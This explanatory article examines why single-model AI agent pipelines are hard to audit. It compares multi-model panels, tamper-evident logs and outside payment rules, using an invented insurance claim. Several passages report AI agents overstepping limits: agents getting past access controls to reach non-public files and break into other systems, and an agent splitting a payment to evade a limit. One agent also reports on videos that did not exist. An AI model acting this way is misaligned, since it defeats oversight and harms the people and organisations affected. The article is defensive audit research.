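# Hallucination, bias amplification and untraceable decisions in AI agents: why single-model pipelines are hard to audit

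## What an AI agent pipeline is, and what an audit of one must establish

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it picks an action, such as a search, a payment or a file edit, reads the result, and picks again until the task is complete. An agent pipeline is the whole workflow around that loop, from the incoming data to the downstream systems (the databases, services, people and other agents that receive the output and act on it). In a single-model pipeline, one model makes every judgement, and no other model or independent check reviews any of them. Critics hold that nobody can properly audit such a pipeline. An audit here means that someone other than the builder examines what a system did, on what basis and under whose authority.

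### From one answer to a chain of actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it never does. At any higher setting, an answer is one of many that the same model could have given to the same prompt, and someone who reads only that answer cannot tell whether it was nearly certain or about as likely as several others.

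On ordinary servers, a language model can often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from Thinking Machines, describes how engineers asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. They differed because a server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed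 test, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

An agent strings such answers together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop like this:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history at step $t$, which begins with the task description. The model's decision rule $\pi$ turns that history into an action $\alpha_t$, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ appends both to the history. Everything the agent has done and received therefore becomes input to its next choice, and the loop itself has no step that distinguishes false statements in the history from true ones.

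A pipeline can contain several agents and still depend on one model. Kim and colleagues classify systems by the number of agents. They count one loop under one model as a single-agent system, even if the model reviews its own work, because the review happens inside the same loop. If systems are classified by the number of models instead, seven agents that all run on the same model and pass results from one to the next, with nothing else checking them, also form a single-model pipeline.

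### An insurance agent

One invented example will serve throughout. An insurer has an agent that settles household claims, and a customer reports water damage to a kitchen floor and attaches a plumber's invoice. The agent then does five things:

1. It reads the claim, the invoice and the customer's record.
2. It looks up the policy.
3. It decides whether the policy covers the loss, and for how much.
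4. It calls the payment service, or sends a refusal.
5. It writes a short note into the customer record, which later runs will read.

Real insurers are not far from this. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company fully automated the processing of 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, though not necessarily with a language-model agent. For small food-spoilage claims in Australia, it uses seven agents for tasks ranging from coverage checks to fraud detection. A human makes the final payout decision on those claims, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, whereas the invented insurer has removed that human.

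A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its input but presented as fact. In the kitchen case, one could occur when the agent misreads the date on the invoice, or at step 3, when it applies an exclusion for slow leaks that the policy does not contain. A hallucination may be most harmful in the note at step 5. If the agent falsely writes that the customer admitted to a leak of several months, it will read that claim on its next run as part of the company's own records.

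Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups or options. Suppose the agent demands extra evidence more often when a claim is written in clumsy English. Each demand might look reasonable on its own, so an auditor would have to compare many files to find the bias. Bias amplification is growth in such a difference from one stage of a process to a later one. It would occur here if the notes described those customers as poorly documented and later runs refused more of their claims as a result.

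The third fault, a missing record, harms no customer directly but removes the evidence needed to find the other two. It can arise at any step. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover it. Similarly, if the log of step 2 reads only "policy lookup, successful", an auditor cannot see which policy text the agent received. A log can also omit whole events. For example, the payment service might reject a payment for exceeding a limit, and the agent might split the sum in two and try again. If the log holds only the two payments that went through, they look routine.

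### Five questions for an auditor

An auditor works from the trace, the stored record of an agent run's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results, in order. Audits often start late. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) describes how, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, did not receive notice until 10 September.

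There are several lists of what an auditor should ask. Nian and colleagues have five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence deserves trust. Goli asks about the agent's identity, its current permissions, the reason the system allowed a particular action, the material the agent took in beforehand, and whether anyone can stop it and reconstruct events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets the general standard that an agent's decisions and actions must stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". For the refused kitchen claim, an auditor needs answers to these:

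1. What did the system see?
2. What did it do?
3. Under whose authority did it act?
4. Why did it act that way?
5. Would it do so again?

Compliance is not a separate item because it follows from the first three answers and a written policy. The trustworthiness of the evidence affects all five answers. Neither Goli's list nor Nian and colleagues' list includes whether the agent would do the same again, though a customer whose claim was refused, or a regulator reviewing many refused claims, would surely ask.

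An auditor can use a good log to establish what the system saw, what it did and who authorised it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with made-up records from a firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log names a permission. An entry made three seconds earlier by the server that issues permissions shows that a user approved exactly that recipient and that attachment, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery. These three separately written records agree, and the email met the policy. For another email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching permission. That one email is enough to contradict the firm's claim that it followed its policy. For the insurer, the equivalent records would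 come from a payment service and a register of approvals.

This holds only if the log contains the right fields. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the system kept the rule, however many events it holds. For example, if large payouts need a claims handler's approval and the log omits the amounts, an auditor cannot tell from the log which payouts needed approval.

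It is harder to establish why a decision was made. Zhao notes that even a full set of records cannot establish what the approving person understood or intended. The log doesn't capture an agent's reasons either, though the cause is different. The trace can show that the slow-leak clause was in the history before the refusal, but not that the refusal depended on it, since the plumber's invoice, an old note and the customer's phrasing were in the history as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers also log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. That gives the auditor more to read, but a reasoning trace is also text that the model produced, and it may leave out what drove the decision.

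The log of one run can't show whether the agent would do the same thing again, because it records only one of many possible outcomes. Finding out requires repeating the run, and the results when researchers have done so are not reassuring. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks, 1,140 runs in all, with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 across repeats and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The wording of the final answer matched less than 5% of the time. Differences in arguments did not predict failure in these tasks, where many were harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice". But in a claims pipeline the payout is an argument, so a difference would cost somebody money.

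Yagubyan's models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at temperature 1. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with release dates up to mid-2026, running each task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. If $p$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. Scores were low across all the models because agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. One of the two test suites simulated customer service, with refunds and cancellations, and the most common rule violation in that suite was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues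 also note that compliance is harder to audit when the sequence of actions varies.

An insurer that controls its own servers could come close to exact replay with the method from Thinking Machines, provided it had kept the model version and every input as it stood on the day. It could not rely on the current customer record, because the agent changed it at step 5. Even a perfect replay would show only that the same file yields the same refusal, not how the agent would handle a slightly different file from the next customer with a wet kitchen.

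### Explained, governed, correct

Bandara, Hewa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning*, use explainability to mean the ability to understand why an agent produced a given output. They use responsibility to mean how people govern the agent's behaviour, which covers whether it stays within safety limits and policy, and whether someone can be held to account for it. An insurer may have one without the other. It could enforce a strict payment limit and name a manager who answers for every refusal, yet not know why the agent turned down the kitchen claim. It could also understand that the agent penalises clumsy English and do nothing about it.

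A decision can have both properties and still be wrong. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test from Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 synthetic claim files in motor, property and health insurance. Each file requires an average of about 23 rule judgements, such as whether the customer disclosed a fact truthfully. Six models decided whether to pay and were right in 74% to 80% of cases, while human claims experts were right in almost 97% of a sample of the files. In 2% to 5% of cases, a model judged every rule correctly but got the payout decision wrong, so an auditor who checked only the rule judgements would have missed the error.

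The reverse was far more common. In 48% to 67% of cases, the model made the right payout decision but misjudged at least one rule. GPT-5.6-Sol had the best rule accuracy of the six models, yet three in five of its correct decisions came with at least one rule error. The researchers asked about each rule and about the payout in separate requests, so the rule errors may not have been steps toward the payout decision. But the figures do show that a model's answers about the rules are a poor guide to its verdict on the claim, which is a problem for anyone who asks the model why it refused one. Real files may well be harder, because they have gaps and contradictions that the synthetic ones lack.

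Bandara and colleagues argue that one model on its own cannot reliably provide explainability or responsibility, and they want several models to work in parallel under another that takes the final decision. Their rivals would rely on records and rules outside the model, or keep one model and check its answers against outside evidence. Five disputed questions separate them:

- Does a hallucination breed further ones as the agent acts on it, or do later steps tend to catch it?
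- Does a small bias grow from step to step?
- When one model gets a claim wrong, do other models get it wrong in the same way?
- Does a central model that compares several answers remove errors, or add its own?
- Can anyone, even with a complete trace, establish why an agent acted as it did?

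## The case for several models and one reasoning layer

Developers who distrust an agent usually tighten its prompt, filter its output with fixed rules, or keep logs for later review. Bandara and colleagues argue that none of this addresses the real problem, which is that the pipeline is structured to rely on one model for all its judgement.

### The charges against a single model

A single model returns one answer and no alternatives. If it refuses the kitchen claim, an auditor cannot see from the file that the policy could also support a payment. The auditor also cannot see how uncertain the model was.

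Another criticism is that in many systems, the model that made the decision also writes the justification for it. If it misread the policy, the justification will probably rest on the same misreading, and no other model has reviewed the file.

Finally, a single-model pipeline has no separate step that applies the insurer's rules between judgement and action. An error goes straight to the payment service and the customer record. So does the effect of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in data such as the small print on an invoice.

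### From one prompt to one decision

The proposed design has a panel of different models, which Bandara and colleagues call a consortium, and a reasoning model above it. Each judgement goes through five steps:

1. Ordinary software, the orchestration layer, writes one prompt and assembles one shared context. It sends both, unchanged, to every model on the panel.
2. The models work in parallel, and none of them can see another's answer.
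3. The software stores every answer word for word and filters out nothing.
4. Once all the models have finished, the reasoning model receives their answers, the original prompt and context, and any policy or safety rules. It compares the answers, looks for conflicts and faulty logic, and flags claims that lack support.
5. The reasoning model issues one decision. Where the panel disagreed, it settles the conflict, lowers its stated confidence or marks the point as uncertain. Only then can any downstream action start.

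The argument depends most on the isolation in step 2. If the second model had access to the first one's answer, it might agree only because it copied that answer. Because every model gets the same prompt and context, a difference between two answers must come from the models or from chance in sampling, not from the input.

The published workflows instruct the reasoning model to prefer findings that several models support, treat a lone finding with caution, and add no facts of its own. In the medical workflows, its inputs include the original image or conversation. But in a workflow that writes news podcasts, its prompt lists only the topic and three draft scripts, so it can check the drafts against each other but not against the news articles.

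Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows*, call the reasoning agent the "final auditor". This is a looser sense of the word than the one used here, because the agent is part of the system it reviews. The guide also covers the steps after a decision, such as publishing the podcast workflow's scripts on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing files. At first an agent did this through a general-purpose connection, but it often picked the wrong tool or guessed at the settings, and it failed unpredictably. Giving it a single purpose-built tool helped, but the engineers eventually removed the model from this step and used ordinary code. Another agent, which had to both plan and produce a video, sometimes reported on videos that did not exist. An insurer that followed this advice would use language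 models to judge the claim and ordinary code to make the payment.

### The kitchen claim with three models

Suppose the plumber's invoice is for 1,900 euros. The orchestration layer sends the claim, the invoice, the customer's record and the policy to models A, B and C. Model A would pay the full 1,900. Model B would pay 1,650, because the policy has a deductible of 250. Model C would reject the claim, citing an exclusion for slow leaks.

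The reasoning model now has the policy, the insurer's rules and three different answers. It finds the deductible in the policy but no exclusion for slow leaks, so it marks model C's reason for refusing the claim as unsupported and settles on 1,650 euros. The insurer's rules require a claims handler to approve anything above 1,000 euros, so code calls the payment service only after a handler has approved the decision. If model C had worked alone, the customer would have received a refusal based on a clause that doesn't exist.

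An auditor who later opens this file finds the three answers, the comparison and the rule that sent the case to a handler. Across many files, the auditor could also see whether C keeps inventing exclusions, or whether one model asks customers with clumsy English for extra evidence when the other two don't ask for it on the same files. In a single-model pipeline, the auditor could find that bias only by comparing different customers, whose claims also differ in other ways.

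All of this depends on the models making different mistakes. If A and B had also cited the slow-leak exclusion, the reasoning model would have received unanimous answers, and its instructions would have favoured refusal.

### Explanation from disagreement, responsibility from control

Bandara and colleagues attribute explainability to the panel of models, because people can inspect the competing answers and see where they diverge. They assign responsibility to the reasoning layer, where all rules apply and which alone has the authority to decide. This design separates proposing an answer from making the final decision, whereas a single-model pipeline mixes the two.

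The panel explains a decision in an unusual sense. An auditor can see what other models concluded from the same file, and so whether the decision was contested and on what point. The panel doesn't show what went on inside any of the models, although most people who ask why an agent refused a claim want to know what led it to refuse. Its advantage over a written justification is that the auditor can see that C refused and A did not without having to trust either model's account of itself.

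The prompt for a workflow that suggests psychiatric diagnoses forbids each panel model to express uncertainty unless no diagnosis applies. Any doubt must then show up as disagreement between the models, which the reasoning model has to turn into a rating of high, moderate or low confidence. The dental and reflex prompts, by contrast, ask each model to state its own uncertainty as well.

Bandara and colleagues demonstrated the design on five workflows:

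- writing news podcasts from web articles
- interpreting recordings of a muscle reflex, the H-reflex, for sports medicine and neurology
- grading gum inflammation tooth by tooth from photographs
- suggesting a psychiatric diagnosis from a conversation between doctor and patient
- classifying radio signals to spot intrusions in 5G networks

The podcast panel consisted of general models from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The other panels used open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) with extra training for the task. *Flowr* (2026) later applied the same design to supermarket supply chains, and *BaseCamp* (2026) applied it to DNA sequencing. *BaseCamp* also includes a written reason with every output. When the system accepts or rejects a sample, for example, the reason includes the measurement and the threshold that decided the result.

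### Why not a vote, a discussion or a policy engine?

Each part of the design has older relatives, and Bandara and colleagues explain why they think those fall short.

Ensembles of language models combine several answers by majority vote, by weighted average or by picking the most confident one. Bandara and colleagues accept that this makes answers more robust, but they object that it treats the answers as numbers to add up, so it neither gives reasons nor applies a policy. A vote on the amount of the kitchen claim would have been a three-way tie. A vote on coverage alone would have been two to one in favour, but nobody would have checked whether the exclusion existed.

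Some evidence suggests that plain voting wastes information. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, put questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to three small open-weight models, and trained a separate program to predict which answer was right, using features such as how similar the answers were. On about 800 test questions, the program beat majority voting by 8.1 percentage points and the best single model by 4.6. Voting was therefore 3.5 points worse than using the best model alone, presumably because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one.

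That is evidence against voting, but not necessarily for a reasoning model. Kallem's program is a conventional statistical learner trained on questions with known answers. Kallem chose it partly because language models that judge other models can be biased, change their verdicts when the prompt changes slightly, and be manipulated. An insurer with thousands of settled claims could train such a program too, but it would still need something else to apply its rules.

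In a discussion, the models read each other's answers and revise their own. The best-known early example comes from Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, who used ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For up to three rounds, each then sees the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores, along with a few sample explanations that had previously corrected the other models' mistakes, and it may change its mind. The discussion stops early if all three agree. In round $r$ the team's answer is

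$$\hat a^{(r)} = \arg\max_a \sum_i f\big(p_i^{(r)}\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(a_i^{(r)} = a\big)$$

Here $a_i^{(r)}$ is model $i$'s answer, $p_i^{(r)}$ is its stated confidence, and $f$ rescales that confidence. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the model gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so each answer's score is the sum of the rescaled confidences of the models that gave it. The final answer is the one with the highest score.

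*ReConcile* beat the best debate among several copies of one model by 11.4% on a test of date calculations. Chen and colleagues credit the variety of models for much of the gain. Copies of one model share their training data, so they also share its gaps. Most of the tests used samples of only 100 questions, and *ReConcile*'s three models are long obsolete. But Bandara and colleagues make the same argument for mixing models.

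Bandara and colleagues raise three objections to *ReConcile*: it does not keep intermediate answers for inspection, it has no explicit way to signal uncertainty, and it relies on task-specific rules of thumb. The second seems to conflict with the confidence scores, which are used in both the discussion and the vote. The third also looks overstated, since the same rescaling worked on all seven benchmarks. Their general point about discussion is stronger. After the first round the answers are no longer independent, so an auditor can't tell whether a model found the deductible in the policy or adopted another model's confident answer. And since the models only converge on an answer, no component is responsible for enforcing the insurer's rules.

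Policy engines sit outside the models, check actions against written rules and keep logs. Bandara and colleagues grant that such engines give strong guarantees of responsibility, but object that they work separately from the models' reasoning and never compare alternatives. In the kitchen case, an engine could hold back a payment above the limit, but a refusal based on an invented clause might break none of its rules. The weakness in this argument is that their own reasoning layer is a language model, which can misapply a rule in a way that a few lines of code would not.

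### From juries to commercial products

Researchers often use a strong model to grade other models' answers, and around 2024 the usual grader was GPT-4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter et al., 2024) also tested pooled judgements, using three smaller models from different companies that scored each answer separately and a simple rule to combine their scores. The paper measured agreement with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of factual questions, the jury reached 0.763 and GPT-4 reached 0.627. Much of that gap came from the prompt, since GPT-4 reached 0.725 when instructed not to overthink.

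Verga and colleagues also found, on another set of questions, that each model received its most generous marks, relative to the human graders, when it graded itself. A reasoning layer could show the same bias when it judges drafts from its own model. In the sample code of their guide, Bandara and colleagues run the reasoning agent on the same OpenAI model as one of the three drafting agents. The later paper mostly uses GPT-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that is not on the panel.

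Juries are still in use. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury of three models to make more than 10,000 assessments of other models' diagnostic work, because expert panels could not have scored that many. The jury's scores agreed fairly well with the human panels' but were consistently stricter. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines a harsher rule for database code, which passes only if every judge accepts it. Bandara and colleagues' reasoning model differs from these juries in that it writes the final answer itself instead of grading finished work.

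Several products from 2026 come closer to that. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, offers a function called Fusion. According to OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, a panel of models answers the prompt in parallel, each with access to web search. An analyst model then lists where the answers agree, where they contradict each other, what only some covered, and what all missed. The developer's own model reads this analysis and writes the final answer. Comparison and decision are therefore separate jobs, whereas Bandara and colleagues give both to one model. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) announced a version for an open-source router, a program that directs each request to a suitable model. This version keeps the policies and traces inside the router, so they stay on the operator's side, which should appeal to a company that expects audits.

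*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes two variants of Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write separate reports, and a judge model summarises where they agree and differ. Council keeps both full reports and lets the user choose between them, but it is open only to users in an early-access programme. In Critique, one model drafts a report and a second reviews and improves it. When GPT-5.2 graded the results of 100 research tasks, Critique scored 2.58 points higher than the single-model version on factual accuracy and 3.33 points higher on breadth and depth. This result supports using a second model as a reviewer, but doesn't test running models in parallel, as Council does.

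These products mostly produce text for a person to read. Bandara and colleagues want to use the same arrangement to control actions, where a system that merges three answers incorrectly could move money before anyone reads the result.

### The cost in calls and time

Bandara and colleagues publish no figures for cost or delay, but their design implies more of both. With $n$ models on the panel, each judgement takes $n+1$ calls instead of one. An insurer that used a three-model panel for each of three steps (reading the claim, deciding it and writing the note) would make 12 calls per claim instead of three. The last call in each round is also long, because its input includes every panel answer as well as the original material. OpenRouter estimates that its own three-model panel costs four to five times as much as a single answer, and that the cost rises in proportion to the size of the panel.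 *ReConcile* needs three, six or nine calls per question, depending on how long the discussion lasts.

Using small models can offset some of this cost. At 2024 prices, Verga and colleagues' jury of three small models cost one-eighth to one-seventh as much as GPT-4 alone. But the jury only had to check answers, mostly against a reference, which is easier than deciding a claim.

The delay follows from the rule that the reasoning model waits for the whole panel. If $t_i$ is the time model $i$ takes and $t_R$ the time the reasoning model takes, one judgement lasts

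$$T = \max(t_1, \dots, t_n) + t_R$$

Suppose three models run in parallel and take 4, 6 and 15 seconds, and the reasoning model then takes 10. The decision takes 25 seconds, 15 of which are spent waiting for the slowest model. OpenRouter has a preset for agents that need quick replies, with a panel of models that run at similar speeds.

An extra half minute hardly matters for a kitchen-floor claim. The cost of the extra calls matters more, because the insurer pays for them on every claim, including the easy ones. OpenRouter's default saves money by using the panel only when the developer's model classifies a prompt as needing it. For the insurer, one model would then select which claims get a second opinion, and nobody would check its selections.

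## The rival cases: outside records and rules, or one model with outside checks

A panel uses its extra model calls to get more opinions about the claim. Its critics propose two other ways to spend that money, which an insurer could combine. Some think an audit depends on what surrounds the model, namely a record that the agent can't rewrite and rules that it can't overrule, and that the number of models hardly matters. Others would keep one capable model, because one trace is easier to follow than four. They would ask it the same question several times to see how much the answer varies, then check the answer against the policy, a database or a calculation.

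### What a usable record holds

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who authorised them. In one invented case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt template and settings it ran with, who approved the release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In many companies those facts are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads, so the record has to begin before the agent runs. Ojewale and colleagues want every prompt, document index, tool definition and safety policy to carry a version number, with a name and a time for each change.

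For the kitchen claim, a usable record would hold at least this:

| Field | In the kitchen claim | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | The claim, invoice, policy text and old notes, as the model received them | Whether the slow-leak exclusion was in front of the model |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt template, temperature, tool definitions | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
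| Tool calls | Each request with its arguments, the data returned, and failed attempts | Whether the agent retried a rejected payment in two halves |
| Permissions | The payment limit in force at that moment, and the version of the rule | Whether the payment was within the agent's authority |
| Approvals | Who approved what amount, to which payee, and when | Whether a person agreed to this payment or to another one |

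The first row is harder to fill than it looks because the code that runs between model calls, often called the harness, assembles each prompt and, on long runs, shortens the history to make it fit. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the harness is where audit evidence "is produced or lost". If the log contains the plumber's full invoice but the harness gave the model a two-line summary, the auditor will check the decision against a document the model never received.

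Existing logs lack much of what the table lists. The same paper describes a test in which researchers replayed agent logs through software that checks rules about the order and timing of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action. With logs like these, an insurer couldn't check a rule such as "no payout within a day of a change to the customer's bank details".

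### A three-entry hash chain

A complete record is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. At the second, an append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. At the third, a hash-chained log connects the entries so that an edit breaks the chain. At the fourth, a signed log also lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system. Only two of the agent-auditing approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

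A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of text. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry's content and on the fingerprint before it. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which moves permission checks off the machine that runs the agent, computes each one with a standard function called SHA-256 from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content. Those hashes are 64 characters long, so here is a toy version that anyone can check by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number and the amount it mentions, and keep the last three digits:

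$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + i + x_i) \bmod 1000, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy lookup: deductible 250 | 000 | 251 |
| 2 | Decision: pay 1,650 | 251 | 409 |
| 3 | Payment sent: 1,650 | 409 | 516 |

Suppose someone later edits entry 2 to read 1,900. Its fingerprint should now be 659, but the log holds 409. If the forger corrects that too, entry 3 still names 409 as its predecessor. So the forger has to recompute entry 3 as well, which gives 266, and the chain is consistent again. Only a person who noted down 516 beforehand can tell that anything happened. (The toy function is also easy to cheat, since adding exactly 1,000 to an amount leaves the fingerprint unchanged. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can find such a substitute.)

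The chain therefore needs an outside anchor. *aiAuthZ* lets the operator fetch the latest hash and deposit it in external storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator keeps everything in-house. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes a small open-source logging package that addresses this with a witness outside the operator's control, which periodically stores the count of entries and the latest hash. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, has a commercial interest in the argument because he plans to fund the package by selling a hosted witness service. However, the three-entry example suggests he is right about the gap.

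Insurers also have to delete personal data at some point, which is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody may alter. In *aiAuthZ* the hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, not the encrypted content itself, so the operator can delete the content later and the chain still verifies. The remaining record proves that the agent made a certain decision on a certain file, but without the file an auditor can't answer the first of the five questions, what the system saw.

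### Who writes the record

A hash chain protects the entries it contains but can't detect events that nobody logged. Zhao proves this with two imagined histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both authorised, and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third, unauthorised email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, down to the signatures, so no method that reads only the log can confirm that every email was authorised. For the insurer, the missing entry would be a fourth payment on a day when the agent's log lists three. The auditor therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, such as the payment service's own ledger, to check that every entry in either record has a match in the other.

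A single unapproved payment disproves the claim that a person approves every payment, as in Zhao's email example, but confirming the claim requires outside records in which any violation would have appeared. If the insurer lost the approval register for that hour in a data migration, Zhao would have the auditor report "undecidable" and name the missing record, because someone may have approved the payment even though the file has no record of it.

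Agent software today seldom keeps a record independent of the harness. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, and in all sixteen the harness alone writes the record. The researchers also ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks and gave the resulting records to AI models from three vendors and to a panel of people. These readers could name the fault that had spoiled a run in up to nine cases out of ten. But even the best reader noticed only half of the changes the researchers made to the records, and the two readers that were best at naming faults couldn't tell what a harness had left out. Comparing each record with a separate ledger of what had passed between harness and model revealed both omissions and additions. Zhao cites a result from the same project in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside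 the harness flagged all 28.

So the insurer should probably worry less about the cryptography than about who writes the record. The same applies to the panel design, where the file holds more answers but still has only one writer if a single orchestration layer records them all.

### Rules the model can't overrule

Outside rules can also block a bad payment before it happens. The model produces a request, such as "pay 1,900 euros on this claim to this account", and other software carries it out. If that software holds the payment credentials and the agent doesn't, it can check each request against fixed rules before paying. In the arrangement *aiAuthZ* describes, the machine that runs the agent holds neither keys nor policy, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could change the model's requests but not its permissions.

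Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, describes a demonstration of AI Passport, a product from the software company ServiceNow. An agent had permission to process refunds under 25 dollars. A refund of 18 dollars went through, and the software stopped a request for 40, whatever the model's reasons were.

The rule has to match the way an agent might get round it. With a limit of 1,000 euros per payment, the insurer's agent could send the 1,900 in two halves of 950. A rule over the whole claim closes that route. If $s$ is what the insurer has already paid on the claim and $a$ is the new amount, the gateway pays without approval only when

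$$s + a \le 1000$$

The first payment of 950 passes. The second would bring the total to 1,900, so the gateway holds it until a handler approves. Zhao would also tie the approval to the exact amount and payee, since a click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window proves only that somebody clicked. Approving payments one by one may teach people to click without reading. A handler can instead approve a listed batch at once, and that approval can still be checked.

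Enforcement also produces evidence. Goli wants the policy layer to record each authorisation decision, with the policy version and inputs it used, so that nobody has to reconstruct the decision from the model's reasoning. Nian and colleagues found that checking an action before execution and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for the three-model panel in the earlier example.

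An agent may find a way around the gateway. Goli recounts how OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 used flaws in an internal package service to reach the internet, despite controls meant to prevent this, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. People may also give an agent too much permission to begin with, and software is not yet good at spotting that. Zhao tested five rules, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP, on 1,187 agent configurations to find those with more privilege than the task needed. The rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration.

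The main weakness, though, is that the record wouldn't show whether the refusal was right. Every field in the kitchen file could be present and signed, every rule could hold, and the refusal could still be based on an exclusion that doesn't exist. A trace is also a doubtful guide to why a model decided as it did. Defenders reply that nobody can yet offer much better. Ojewale and colleagues point to research on the limits of interpreting and probing very large models, and conclude that transparency about the process is the more practical aim. Nian and colleagues add that without evidence of the process, nobody can be held to account. That is a good answer for a regulator who asks who is responsible for the refusal, but it does little for the customer, who mostly wants to know whether the policy covers the floor.

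### What the law and the draft standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logging, but only for high-risk systems, meaning those for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, and those built into the regulated products of Annex I. *Article 12* requires that these systems can automatically log events over their whole lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the reference database, the input that matched, and the people who verified the result. The article names no fields for other high-risk systems, so it doesn't settle whether a logged policy lookup must include the policy text.

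Article 13, on transparency, requires that deployers (the organisations that use a system) be able to interpret its output and receive instructions that also cover the logs. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Zhao notes that a log of approval clicks is not evidence of either. The European Commission's official text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists a decision about them. Providers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation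 that financial services law already requires of them.

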